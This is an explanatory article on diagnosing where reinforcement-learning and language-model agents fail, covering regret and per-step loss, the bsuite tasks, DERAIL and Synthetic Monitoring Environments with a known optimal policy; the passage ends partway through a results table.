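# Finding where learned agents fail with controllable test environments

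## What an average score hides and what a known best policy reveals

A learned agent is a computer program that has learned through training how to act over a series of steps. Some play video games or steer simulated robots. Others combine a large language model with software that lets it edit code, operate websites or run commands. Many are trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards.

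People usually evaluate an agent by running it on a collection of tasks and reporting an aggregate score, such as the success rate or the mean total reward, averaged over whole tasks or episodes (runs from start to finish). From this score, readers can learn how often the agent fails but little about where in the run it went wrong or why. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of how to diagnose language-model agents, starts from this gap. Two agents can reach the same failed outcome for different reasons and so need different repairs.

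Evaluators can uncover some of what an average score hides by building the test environment themselves. They can set the layout, rules, difficulty and starting point one at a time. Because they know the rules completely, they can often work out the best possible behaviour and compare the agent's choices with it. Making this comparison precise requires a few definitions, which a task with two decisions is enough to introduce.

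### A maze with two forks

An agent stands at fork A of a small maze and can go left or right. Left leads to fork B, where going left again leads to a treasure worth 1. Right leads to another fork, where both passages are dead ends. Each episode therefore has two choices, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it goes left both times.

The maze is the environment, the simulated world the agent acts in. An environment consists of its states (here, the fork where the agent stands), the actions allowed in each state, the way actions change the state, and the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed. A policy may involve chance, as in "toss a coin and go left on heads". An optimal policy earns the highest achievable expected total reward, which is the total reward averaged over all the chance in the policy and the environment. In the maze,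 an optimal policy goes left at A and B and earns 1. Several policies are optimal because the agent's choice at the dead-end fork doesn't affect the reward.

Suppose agent 1 tosses a coin at fork A and always goes left at fork B, while agent 2 always goes left at A and tosses a coin at B. Both find the treasure half the time, so both score 0.5, and running more episodes would not distinguish them by score. But agent 2 needs extra training only on fork B, which would not help agent 1 because all its mistakes happen at A.

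An average score can also hide differences between agents that use phone apps and websites. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) constructs a similar pair of agents for this setting. One often fails when it has to act repeatedly within the same kind of screen, the other when it has to move on to the next, and a score that doesn't distinguish between these failures is equal for both. The paper also examines real failures across eight agents and six apps and websites, where 20% of the states accounted for 60.4% of the failures on average. The confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 36.1% to 76.2%, and some clustering would appear even if agents erred equally often everywhere, because busy screens collect more failures. In three of the apps, the busiest quarter of the states took about half of all interactions. An experiment with extra guidance gives better evidence that location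 matters. Guidance given only at the weak states raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points, while guidance given at every state lowered it by 3.2. In a stricter test, on recorded runs held out from the search for weak states, the targeted guidance still gained 1.88 points on average.

### Regret and the loss at each step

When the optimal policy is known, an evaluator can assign a value to every action. $V^*(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ to the end of the episode if the agent acts optimally. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. In a task with a fixed number of steps, both values also depend on how many steps remain, so the state includes the step number. In the maze, $V^*$ is 1 at forks A and B and 0 at the dead-end fork. At A, $Q^*$ is 1 for going left and 0 for going right.

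Regret is the optimal policy's expected total reward minus the agent's, or $V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the starting state and $V^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward under the agent's own policy $\pi$. Agents 1 and 2 both have a regret of 0.5. The per-step loss of an action is

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a),$$

the expected total reward that this one action gives up if everything after it is optimal. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the action is an optimal one. Theorists often call it the sub-optimality gap.

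The two quantities fit together exactly. For an episode of $H$ steps, with rewards simply added up,

$$V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(V^*(s_h) - Q^*(s_h,a_h)\big)\right].$$

Regret equals the expected sum of per-step losses along the path the agent itself takes. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, derive this in two lines. Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and picks action $a$. Subtract and add $Q^*(s,a)$:

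$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\big] + \big[Q^*(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)\big].$$

The first bracket is the per-step loss. Both terms in the second bracket begin with the same action, so they have the same immediate reward and the same probabilities for the next state $s'$, and differ only in what happens afterwards. The second bracket is therefore the expected value of $V^*(s') - V^{\pi}(s')$, which is the left-hand side one step later. Repeating the split until the episode ends, where both values are zero, leaves only the per-step losses. If the policy is stochastic, the same steps hold on average over its actions.

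We can see this more intuitively by keeping a running tally of the reward already collected plus $V^*$ of the current state, the most the agent can still expect to collect. The tally starts at the optimal score and ends at the reward the agent actually collected. Each action lowers it, on average, by that action's per-step loss. Luck in the environment also moves the tally up or down, but its effect averages out to zero, so an agent that chose well is not penalized for a bad outcome.

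A wrong turn at A lowers the score by 1, and agent 1 takes it half the time, so its expected loss is 0.5 at A and 0 at B. Agent 2's expected loss is 0 at A and 0.5 at B. The totals are necessarily equal, but the separate losses at A and B distinguish the two agents.

The identity is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies. Under the lemma, the first policy's expected reward minus the second's equals the expected sum of the advantages of the actions along the first policy's path. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the second policy would get from the same state. Taking the agent as the first policy and an optimal policy as the second, then reversing the sign, gives the regret identity. Kakade and Langford worked with discounted rewards,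 where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a fixed factor. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits them with one of the first statements of the lemma and describes versions for fixed-length episodes as ubiquitous. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, sets the fixed-length version as an exercise for students.

*Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) proves in a lemma that when there are several optimal policies, an agent's total loss is the same whichever of them it is measured against. The decisions to which the loss is assigned can change, though. Suppose the dead-end fork offered a reward of 0.5. A policy that goes left at A and left at B is optimal even if it would pass up the reward at that fork, because it never gets there. Measured against that policy, an agent that goes right at A and then collects the reward loses 1 at A and gains back 0.5 at the fork. Measured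 against a policy that would act optimally from every state, the agent loses 0.5 at A and nothing later. The definition of $Q^*$ above gives the second result, because it requires all later actions to be optimal wherever the agent ends up.

### Faults in states the agent never reaches

Agent 3 always goes right at A, and would always go right at B as well. It scores 0 and its regret is 1. By the identity, the whole loss lies at A, because Agent 3 never visits B and no choice at the dead-end fork, where it ends up, can add to the loss. An engineer who therefore repaired only the choice at A would get an agent that still scores 0, with its entire loss now at B.

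| Policy | Score | Loss at A | Loss at B | Loss when started at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: coin toss at A, correct at B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2: correct at A, coin toss at B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 3: wrong at A, wrong at B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss at both forks | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a milder form of the same problem. An agent that tosses a coin at both forks is equally bad at each, but it reaches B only half the time, so B contributes half as much regret as the other fork. Regret weights each fault by how often the agent reaches the state where it matters. On-path states are those the agent reaches by its own choices. Off-path states are those it meets only if the evaluator places it there, and faults in them get zero weight. The regret identity therefore accounts for all the reward an agent lost, but it may leave out much of what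 is wrong with the agent.

The two roles in the lemma can be swapped, so that the optimal policy chooses the path and agent 3's own expected reward is used to value each turn. A correct turn at A then gains nothing, since agent 3 would go on to err at B, and a correct turn at B gains 1, so all of the regret moves to B. Both calculations are right. The first measures the loss from each mistake assuming perfect choices afterwards, while the swapped one measures the gain from each correction assuming the agent follows its own policy afterwards. Because agent 3 has two faults but only one unit of reward to lose, no single way of assigning the loss can show both, and the evaluator has to start the agent at B to observe what it does there.

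Kakade and Langford encountered this problem in training. The mean reward from the ordinary starting point hardly changes when the agent improves in rarely visited states, even where near-optimal performance depends on those states. In one of their examples, which has two states, learning in one state reduced the share of time spent in the other from 0.2 to as little as one in ten million. Their remedy was a restart distribution, in which the experimenter chooses which states the agent starts from. This requires much less than full knowledge of how the environment works, but more than the ability to run the agent and observe it. An evaluator can use it even where nobody can compute $V^*$.

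In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues rebuilt Amidar so that they could set the game's internal state directly. Amidar is a Pac-Man-like Atari game in which the player earns reward the first time it travels along each segment of a grid. A trained agent did well from the usual start. When they filled in one segment in advance, its reward fell to about a tenth, even though the change if anything left it closer to finishing the level. When they filled in up to four segments, or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still.

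A low reward from a new starting point could just mean that less reward is available from there. Witty and colleagues did not know the optimal policy for Amidar, so they trained fresh agents on the altered starts as a reference. Those agents earned 77% of the ordinary reward with filled segments and 90% with moved starting positions. Most of the ordinary reward was therefore still available, and the original agent was failing to collect it.

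They also divide off-path states into those that a different policy could have reached from the ordinary start, such as fork B for agent 3, and valid states that no policy could reach, such as the Amidar board with a segment filled in before play begins. A fault at fork B will surface as soon as someone corrects the choice at A. A fault in an unreachable state matters only if people use the agent in a world that differs from its training world, but the agent cannot have seen such a state in training and memorised what to do. Unreachable states also make for cleaner experiments. A half-finished game from another player differs in many ways at once from what the agent is used to, whereas changing a single variable shows which difference caused the failure.

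### Four answers to "where does it fail?"

So far "where" has meant a step in an episode. Per-step loss can identify that step directly, but there is more than one way to define it. *AgentRx* (2026), a framework for diagnosing failed runs of language-model agents, proposes judging agents "by where recovery becomes impossible". In the maze, this is also the step with the largest loss, since a wrong turn at A takes $V^*$ from 1 to 0. In a long task, they can be different steps. A series of mediocre choices may reduce an agent's chance of success to nearly zero, so the step that finally makes success impossible may have only a small loss.

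Another kind of answer names a property of the task, and finding it requires comparing many tasks. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical self-driving cars with similar success rates. One is almost perfect in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with any weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. A regulator would treat them very differently, and could restrict the first car to clear days. The paper also gives a real example from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which 68 agents attempted 99 simple tasks of fetching a reward in a simulated arena. Two entries, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close. Sparklemotion's success depended little on the reward's size or distance, but it did better when the reward was to its left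 than to its right, which should make no difference.

These tasks came from an existing competition, in which distant rewards also tended to lie behind the agent (the correlation was 0.66). A drop in success with distance could therefore partly be due to the agent's trouble turning round. An evaluator who controls the environment can move the reward further away while keeping it in front of the agent.

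Finding where an agent fails can also mean finding which ability it lacks. Burnell and Burden's group give an example from psychology in which two people both score 75% on a battery of tests, one because of a memory deficit and the other because of a problem with executive function, the capacity to plan and control one's own actions. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does on a given test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure the underlying abilities that cause the results. An estimate of an ability should not change when somebody adds easier or harder items to the test, but making that estimate requires the evaluator to understand how each task's demands act on the ability. Suppose a sign at fork A gives the direction to take at fork B, and agent 2 still chooses at random at B. It may have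 forgotten the sign, or it may never have been able to read it. Either problem would produce the same random choice and the same loss of 0.5. Moving the sign to fork B removes the need for memory, so if agent 2 then goes left every time, the problem was probably memory.

Finally, an agent may be competent and pursue the wrong goal. For example, it may have learned to walk towards lamps because a lamp always hung on the way to the treasure during training. If the lamp now hangs to the right of fork A, the agent always goes right, with a per-step loss of 1. An agent that cannot tell left from right may incur losses in the same place. But if the reward were for reaching the lamp, the lamp-follower's loss would be zero. Per-step loss is always relative to a particular reward, so even knowing exactly which step went wrong doesn't show whether the agent lacks an ability or has the wrong goal. To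 tell these apart, the evaluator has to arrange environments in which the intended goal and the learned one lead to different actions.

A single failure can have all four kinds of answer, and each needs its own evidence. Evaluators find the step where the agent fails by comparing the agent with a reference, such as an optimal policy. To find the other three, they need to change the task deliberately.

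### What average scores are good for

Aggregate scores still work for ranking agents. If two agents face the same task from the same start, $V^*$ is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one regret from the other. The difference between their regrets is therefore the difference between their scores with the sign reversed, and we can tell which agent is closer to the optimum without knowing the optimum. Witty and colleagues relied on this when they compared agents in Amidar.

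Averages are also easy to compute, since they need no labels on the tasks and no inspection of individual steps. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) argues for much more detailed reporting, but grants that aggregate metrics give information "at a glance" and make comparison simple. Even *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), whose tests are designed to diagnose agents, gives every experiment a summary score between 0 and 1. A buyer choosing between two agents for work that closely resembles the test may need to know little more than the average.

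An average score alone doesn't show how close an agent is to the best possible performance. If the treasure passage in the maze caved in at random half the time, 0.5 would be the best possible score, and an agent that earned it would have no regret. In the original maze, the same 0.5 is only half of what an agent could earn. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) point out in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can compute the optimal policy in most popular reinforcement-learning benchmarks. Researchers therefore compare agents with humans or with one another, and cannot tell whether an agent has found the best solution or has stalled at a mediocre one.

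An average also depends on the mix of tasks behind it. *Not a Number* describes an agent that succeeds in 50 of 100 navigation trials and then faces 1,000 extra trials with the reward directly in front of it. If it solves them all, its success rate rises from 50% to about 95%, though it navigates no better than before. The 2023 article on reporting cites a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but had an error rate of 34.5% for women with darker skin and 0.8% for men with lighter skin.

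An unchanged score also doesn't show whether an attempt to improve an agent failed. Osband and colleagues describe a researcher who gives an agent what should be better exploration (acting to gain information, as opposed to exploitation, which is acting on information already held) and sees no change in performance. The new exploration may be no better, or exploration may never have been what limited performance. Agent 3 is the extreme case, since successfully repairing either fork alone leaves its score at 0.

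Breaking down an average score requires someone to annotate the tasks. Splitting results into small groups can also produce patterns that are pure chance, so Burnell and Schellaert's group recommend large and varied test sets, corrections for multiple comparisons, and naming the important features in advance where possible. Per-step loss is harder to obtain because it requires $V^*$ and $Q^*$ at every state the agent visits. These values can be calculated for the maze, which has only three states, but not for a commercial phone app. Zhang and colleagues instead used labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect, which show where an error occurred but not how large the loss was.

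## Small tasks that each test one ability: the Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning

An evaluator who suspects that an agent lacks a certain ability can build a task that requires that ability and very little else. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind released a collection of such tasks, the Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning, or bsuite. Osband and colleagues liken them to unit tests, the short programs software engineers use to check one function at a time. Most of the tasks target a named issue, such as exploration, memory, or credit assignment (working out which earlier action led to a later reward).

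Each bsuite experiment fixes a set of environments (often a single task in a range of sizes), a regime of interaction (such as 10,000 episodes), and an analysis that turns the agent's behaviour into plots and the summary score. Osband's group wanted every experiment to target a key issue and to be challenging, scalable, simple enough to remove confounding factors, and fast enough to give results in under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. Running one of their agents through the whole suite cost less than $6 at 2019 cloud prices.

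In bsuite, the "agent" is a learning program that starts each task untrained, and its regret is averaged over its training episodes. A failure therefore means that the program did not learn the task in the time allowed, though it might have done so with more time.

### Deep Sea

Deep Sea tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. A step left gives a reward of 0 and a step right gives $-0.01/N$. If the agent moves right at all $N$ steps, it also receives a reward of 1. The agent has two actions, and which one moves it right varies from cell to cell. The program draws this mapping at random once and keeps it for every episode.

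The optimal policy incurs penalties totalling $N \times 0.01/N = 0.01$ and receives a reward of 1, for a return of 0.99. Always going left returns 0. Until the agent finds the treasure, it sees only the penalties, so everything it has learned favours going left.

Only one of the $2^N$ possible sequences of moves reaches the treasure, so an agent that moves at random succeeds with probability $2^{-N}$ per episode. That is 1 in 1,024 at $N = 10$, about 1 in a million at $N = 20$, and about 1 in $10^{15}$ at $N = 50$. In 10,000 episodes, a random agent will probably find the treasure at $N = 12$, where it needs 4,096 episodes on average, but almost certainly won't at $N = 20$.

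How the learning time grows with $N$ is more informative here than per-step loss, which doesn't help much. A single left turn puts the treasure out of reach for the rest of the episode, so nearly all the loss falls on the first left turn, whether the agent has never seen the treasure or has seen it and failed to learn from it.

Osband and colleagues compared three agents on grids from size 10 to size 50:

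- DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except that 5% of the time it acts at random.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns a policy directly, alongside an estimate of how good each state is.
- Bootstrapped DQN trains a group of value networks, picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The networks disagree about parts of the grid that the agent hasn't visited, so in some episodes the chosen network favours going right and the agent keeps heading that way.

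Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well. Its learning time rose steadily with grid size, up to size 50, while the other two agents failed on large grids. DQN fails because, once it has learned that moving right lowers its reward, it moves right only by chance, with probability 2.5% per step. On the smallest grid, the chance of doing so ten times in a row is about one in $10^{16}$, far lower than if it chose every move by tossing a coin.

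DQN and Bootstrapped DQN performed almost identically on the rest of the suite, which suggests that their exploration methods caused the difference. A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed only the number of networks in the group. Bootstrapped DQN could not solve large grids with fewer than 10 networks, but solved them reliably with 10 or 30.

### Memory Length

In Memory Length, the agent sees a signal of −1 or +1 at the first step of an episode lasting $N$ steps. After that, it sees only a zero and how much time has passed. Its reward depends only on its action at the last step, and is 1 if that action matches the signal and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that remembers the signal gets 1 per episode, while one that guesses averages 0.

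Osband's group ran the same three agents on lengths from 1 to 100. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN learned nothing at any length above 1, as one would expect, because their networks receive only the current observation. The A2C agent had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It did well at every length up to 30 and was no better than chance beyond that.

The agent's settings also use the number 30, as the length of the recorded stretches of steps it trains on. Training works backwards through each stretch and adjusts the agent's recurrent network according to how each step affected the result. When the signal and the reward are more than 30 steps apart, no stretch contains both, so training cannot connect them.

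A test at length 50 alone would not have revealed the sharp drop at 30. A2C would have failed it just as DQN did, and an evaluator might have concluded that neither agent had any memory. A test at length 20 would have shown nothing wrong with A2C. The summary score is the percentage of runs in which the agent's average regret was below 75% of a random policy's, so an agent whose memory faded gradually could get the same score as one with a sharp limit. The full curve distinguishes these two agents, and an engineer who sees the drop at 30 can look for that number in the code. Retraining the agent on stretches of 60 steps would test the explanation, because the drop should then move to about 60.

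### Learning from demonstrations and preferences

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to programs that learn from people. Some imitate demonstrations, and others infer a reward from people's choices between pairs of behaviours.

One of the tasks, RiskyPath, tests for a flaw that theorists had already found in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method infers a reward from demonstrations and assumes the demonstrator can bring about any sequence of events, which makes gambles look too attractive when outcomes are random. RiskyPath offers a safe route to a reward of 1 and a shortcut that is equally likely to give 1 or −100. The method did poorly on this task, while a later version that handles randomness correctly did well.

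Another defect, a built-in bias towards long or short episodes, takes two tasks to expose. In both, the agent can end the episode early or keep it going. The reward for each step is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Two of them matched the expert on the first task but did worse than random on the second. The third succeeded on the second task but failed the first. All three were therefore biased, and each would have looked competent if tested only on the task that suited its bias.

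The paper's case study examines an existing implementation of deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP). The program shows pairs of the agent's runs to a judge, who picks the better one. These experiments used the true reward in place of a human judge. The program then estimates the reward from the choices and trains the agent to maximise that estimate.

DRLHP did worse than the imitation methods on Branching, a path with ten two-way choices where one wrong turn leads to a dead end. Its results also varied widely from run to run. Another task added irrelevant random numbers to the agent's observations. This should have made learning harder, but the mean return was higher with 50 of these numbers than with 5. Freire and colleagues conjectured that the agent's runs were normally too alike, so the judge's choices carried too little information. If the agent reaches an excellent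 state it has never seen before, the estimated reward there is arbitrary, and probably lower than for a decent state it already knows. Training then steers the agent away from that state, so the judge sees no more runs that include it and the estimate stays wrong.

They tried three remedies: training the agent more slowly, taking random actions 10% of the time when collecting runs for comparison, and adding a bonus for visiting states that had rarely appeared in comparisons. All three raised the return on Branching, though slower training raised it only modestly. This supports the conjecture, because the remedies add variety in different ways. Random actions gave the most stable results, with returns similar to or well above the original's on every task. The bonus did poorly on two tasks with large state spaces, perhaps because the agent explored too much. On a single complex benchmark, the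 bonus's gains and losses might have cancelled out.

### From a failed task to a missing ability

Concluding that an agent lacks memory because it failed a memory task assumes that the agent has everything else the task requires. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, checked this for about thirty tasks that researchers had used to study memory or credit assignment. Many needed both. Memory Length passes the check, since it requires a long memory but no long-range credit assignment. (An appendix to the bsuite paper nevertheless labels it a credit assignment task.)

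Ni and colleagues then built two nearly identical mazes. In one, the agent sees a clue at the start, walks down a long corridor and has to turn the way the clue indicated. Agents built on Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, solved it with the clue up to 1,500 steps in the past. In the other maze, the clue is one step behind the starting point, so the agent has to step back and read it first. The same kind of agent failed this maze at 250 steps. Ni and colleagues concluded that the problem was credit assignment, because the step back is rewarded only at the very end and the agents never learned its value. They ruled out memory because the agents had remembered the clue for much longer in the first maze, and the agents' returns showed that they were reaching the end of the corridor. Without the first maze, the failure could easily have been mistaken for a memory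 problem. Because the argument works by elimination, the conclusion could still be wrong if they missed another explanation.

An agent sometimes fails a task for reasons that have little to do with the ability the task is meant to test. Osband's group trained DQN with three different optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. DQN did worse with the simplest optimizer in every category, and particularly badly on tasks that require generalization. An evaluator who had tried only that optimizer might have concluded that DQN itself generalizes poorly.

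A label such as "poor exploration" can be accurate but too coarse to show what needs fixing. Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, studied a close relative of Deep Sea in which the agent must make $L$ correct moves in a row. They proved that a family of exploration methods succeeds there with probability at most $2^{-L}$ per episode, no better than random movement. These methods track how uncertain they are about each action, but they treat the uncertainty in each state as independent of the rest, so they have no tendency to stick to one plan for a whole episode. An engineer who knew only that exploration was poor could improve the uncertainty estimates without fixing the failure.

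An agent can also pass a test without having the ability being tested. If the same button meant "right" in every cell of Deep Sea, an agent could reach the treasure by holding it down. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, proposed a method that picks a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps. This improves exploration in many environments, but its success on a grid with fixed buttons would have little to do with planning what to learn next. Randomly assigning the buttons in each cell removes this shortcut. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) did this because simple searches over policies could solve earlier tasks of this kind.

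Varying the size of a task helps with these problems because rival explanations predict different curves. Testing agents with known defects also helps, because it can show that a task detects the defect it targets. For example, DQN, which has no memory, fails Memory Length, and the flawed inverse method fails RiskyPath. But this only shows that the defect is enough to cause a failure, and another agent may fail the same task for a different reason.

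Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, tested how well an agent's abilities can be inferred from its task results. They studied object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. One team wrote down the abilities of 30 imaginary agents and simulated their results on a set of tasks. A second team, which had not seen these profiles, tried to recover them from the results with a statistical model relating each task's demands to the agents' abilities. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and was especially good at finding the weakness of agents that were otherwise competent.

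The method did not catch the "fraudsters", agents that followed rules such as going to where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups. All the other object-permanence tasks involved platforms, so the model's estimates indicated that the agent lacked object permanence and struggled with platforms. The typical error in the estimates of object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 across all 30 agents but only 0.13 for the 13 agents built entirely from features in the model. The method is much more reliable when the evaluator has anticipated the agent's flaws.

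### Use and criticism since 2019

Researchers soon used bsuite as its makers intended. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) includes a bsuite report on three agents with the same network architecture. *Towards Creating a Standardized Collection of Simple and Targeted Experiments* (2021) proposes a similar collection for recommender systems. DeepMind had planned for a committee to review the experiments every year. The code repository is now archived and was last updated in April 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

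Deep Sea is still in use. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) calls it the canonical test of deep exploration. In all ten runs, the paper's new agent found the treasure on a grid of size 20, taking about 400 episodes on average, while random movement would need about a million. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts how many different cells each agent visits. This count helps explain low scores, because an agent that visits most of the grid and still earns little probably has a different problem from one that never leaves the left-hand side.

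Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) make the most direct criticism of bsuite in *MDP Playground*. They object that its tasks are already too specific and complex for an evaluator to adjust each source of difficulty separately. They also point out that it has no tasks with continuous actions, such as steering to any angle, and none for agents that organise their actions into larger units. Osband's group had already acknowledged the second omission.

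MDP Playground generates even simpler environments, with separate settings for features such as the delay before a reward, the share of action sequences that earn one, and the amount of noise. When Rajan and colleagues varied how common rewards were, the performance of bsuite's own DQN rose in proportion to reward frequency, but that of the other bsuite agents did not. This was because DQN kept exploring at a fixed rate, while the others explored less as they learned. On another toy task, a more advanced variant of DQN did worse than DQN. Rajan and colleagues switched off the variant's components one at a time, found a bug in the code, and then saw the same fault in more complex environments.

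There is limited evidence on whether lessons from toy tasks carry over to larger ones. Rajan and colleagues found in a toy task that performance depended heavily on how long each action lasts. Adjusting the same setting in standard simulated-robot tasks improved some results by as much as 100%. They caution, though, that toy tasks support only high-level conclusions and can't be used to choose an agent's exact settings for a complex environment.

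## Environments generated around a known optimal policy

For their Synthetic Monitoring Environments (SMEs), Pleiss and colleagues use a program that first generates a policy, then builds a task around it by rewarding the agent for acting as that policy would. Evaluators who invent a task usually have to work out the best behaviour afterwards. MDP Playground, for example, draws the rules of a toy task at random, and anyone who wants the optimal policy must then solve the task.

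### A hidden policy inside a cube

An SME simulates no robot or game. The state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and so is the action. With the default of eight state numbers, the state is a point in an eight-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. At each step the environment adds the action to the state and folds the result back into the cube:

$$s' = f(s + aW + b), \qquad f(x) = \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arccos(\cos 2\pi x).$$

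Here $b$ is a fixed offset, and $W$ is a fixed table of weights that spreads each action number over the state numbers. The function $f$ is a triangle wave. It drops the whole-number part of $x$, doubles the remainder if it is at most 0.5, and otherwise returns twice the remainder's distance to 1. For example, adding 0.4 to a state number of 0.3 gives 0.7, which $f$ maps to a new value of 0.6.

Pleiss and colleagues considered simpler ways of keeping the state in bounds. A sigmoid, an S-shaped squashing function, flattens out for large inputs, so states could pile up in a small part of the cube and an agent could do well by learning only that part. Just dropping the whole-number part would make the state jump from 1 to 0. Folding avoids both problems. Pleiss and colleagues prove that if the states are evenly spread and the action is fixed, the next states are evenly spread too, because every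 interval of outputs comes from two intervals of inputs, each half as long.

The proof does not cover an agent that chooses its action based on the state. For example, when the state and action are each a single number and there is no offset, an agent that always plays $a = 1 - s$ makes the sum exactly 1 and lands on 0 at every step.

The hidden optimal policy is a layered network. Each layer takes a list $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs $\Phi(M(x - 0.5))$, where $M$ is a matrix of weights and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and the squared weights in each row of $M$ sum to 12, so each weighted sum has a variance of 1. Sums of many independent numbers are roughly normal, and $\Phi$ turns a standard normal number into an evenly spread one. The optimal actions therefore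 cover the range from 0 to 1 fairly evenly however many layers there are. If they clustered around one value, an agent could succeed by always choosing that value. The approximation is rougher when the state contains few numbers, but in a check on 10,000 random states the actions did not cluster around one value.

### Rewarding closeness

The environment scores an action by its closeness to the optimal action $a^*(s)$:

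$$1 - \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i=1}^{N_a} |a_i - a^*_i(s)|,$$

where $N_a$ is the number of action numbers. An exact match scores 1. An agent that always plays 0.5 is between 0 and 0.5 away from an evenly spread target, or 0.25 on average, so it scores 0.75 without looking at the state. An agent that plays at random is 1/3 away on average and scores 0.67.

The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 when closeness is below 0.75. Pleiss and colleagues gave no signal for large errors because it would mostly be noise. An agent that always plays 0.5 still earns some reward, because its closeness averages 0.75 and is higher than that in about half the states.

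The reward is the same for a bad action and a terrible one, so the evaluation reports how close an agent's actions are to the optimal ones. An agent whose closeness score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 still gets no reward, but the evaluator can see the progress. An agent that is 0.4 off in one of four action numbers and an agent that is 0.1 off in all four both score 0.9, but the evaluator can tell them apart by comparing their actions with the optimal ones.

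### Changing one property at a time

Like MDP Playground, an SME has separate settings for different sources of difficulty, six in all:

- the number of state numbers (8 by default)
- the number of action numbers (4 by default)
- the number of layers in the hidden policy
- the interval between payments, since the environment can hold rewards back and pay them out every $k$ steps
- a minimum below which a step's reward does not count
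- a threshold below which a poor action ends the episode.

Pleiss and colleagues varied these one at a time for three widely used algorithms, with ten training runs per configuration and episodes of 100 steps. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns from runs of its current policy and limits how much each update can change that policy. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) and SAC (soft actor-critic) learn from stored past experience. TD3's policy always chooses the same action in a given state, while SAC's chooses partly at random, and its training objective includes a bonus for varied actions.

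PPO performed best with long intervals between rewards, but a high minimum reward reduced its performance more than that of the others. SAC was the most robust to large numbers of states and actions. TD3 did very well on simple tasks, but its performance fell fastest as the dimensions grew. Pleiss and colleagues present these differences as a check that familiar algorithms behave as expected, not as discoveries. They attribute PPO's performance with long intervals to how it assigns credit over many steps.

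The gap between SAC and TD3 is harder to explain, because Ball and Roberts (2021) argue that the two have much in common underneath and belong to one family of methods. The cause might be SAC's stochastic policy, or it might be the settings, since Pleiss and colleagues used a software library's defaults.

The six settings are also not fully independent. A random action passes the 0.75 cut-off about 44% of the time when an action consists of one number, 25% of the time when it consists of four and 8% when it consists of sixteen, because averaging over more numbers makes a high score by chance less likely. Adding numbers to the action therefore makes early rewards scarcer. If an algorithm performs worse as they are added, the cause may be the larger action space or the lack of reward.

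In a further experiment, Pleiss and colleagues removed exploration by training two algorithms only on recorded data, with 50,000 steps in each dataset. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions, while implicit Q-learning (IQL) also uses the rewards to favour the better ones. The researchers varied the quality of the recordings by blending each optimal action with the output of an unrelated random network. At the highest noise level, the random network's share of the blend varied between 0 and 1.

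| Layers in hidden policy | Noise | Recorded actions | Cloning | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 10 | none | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 50 | none | 1.000 | 0.803 | 0.798 |
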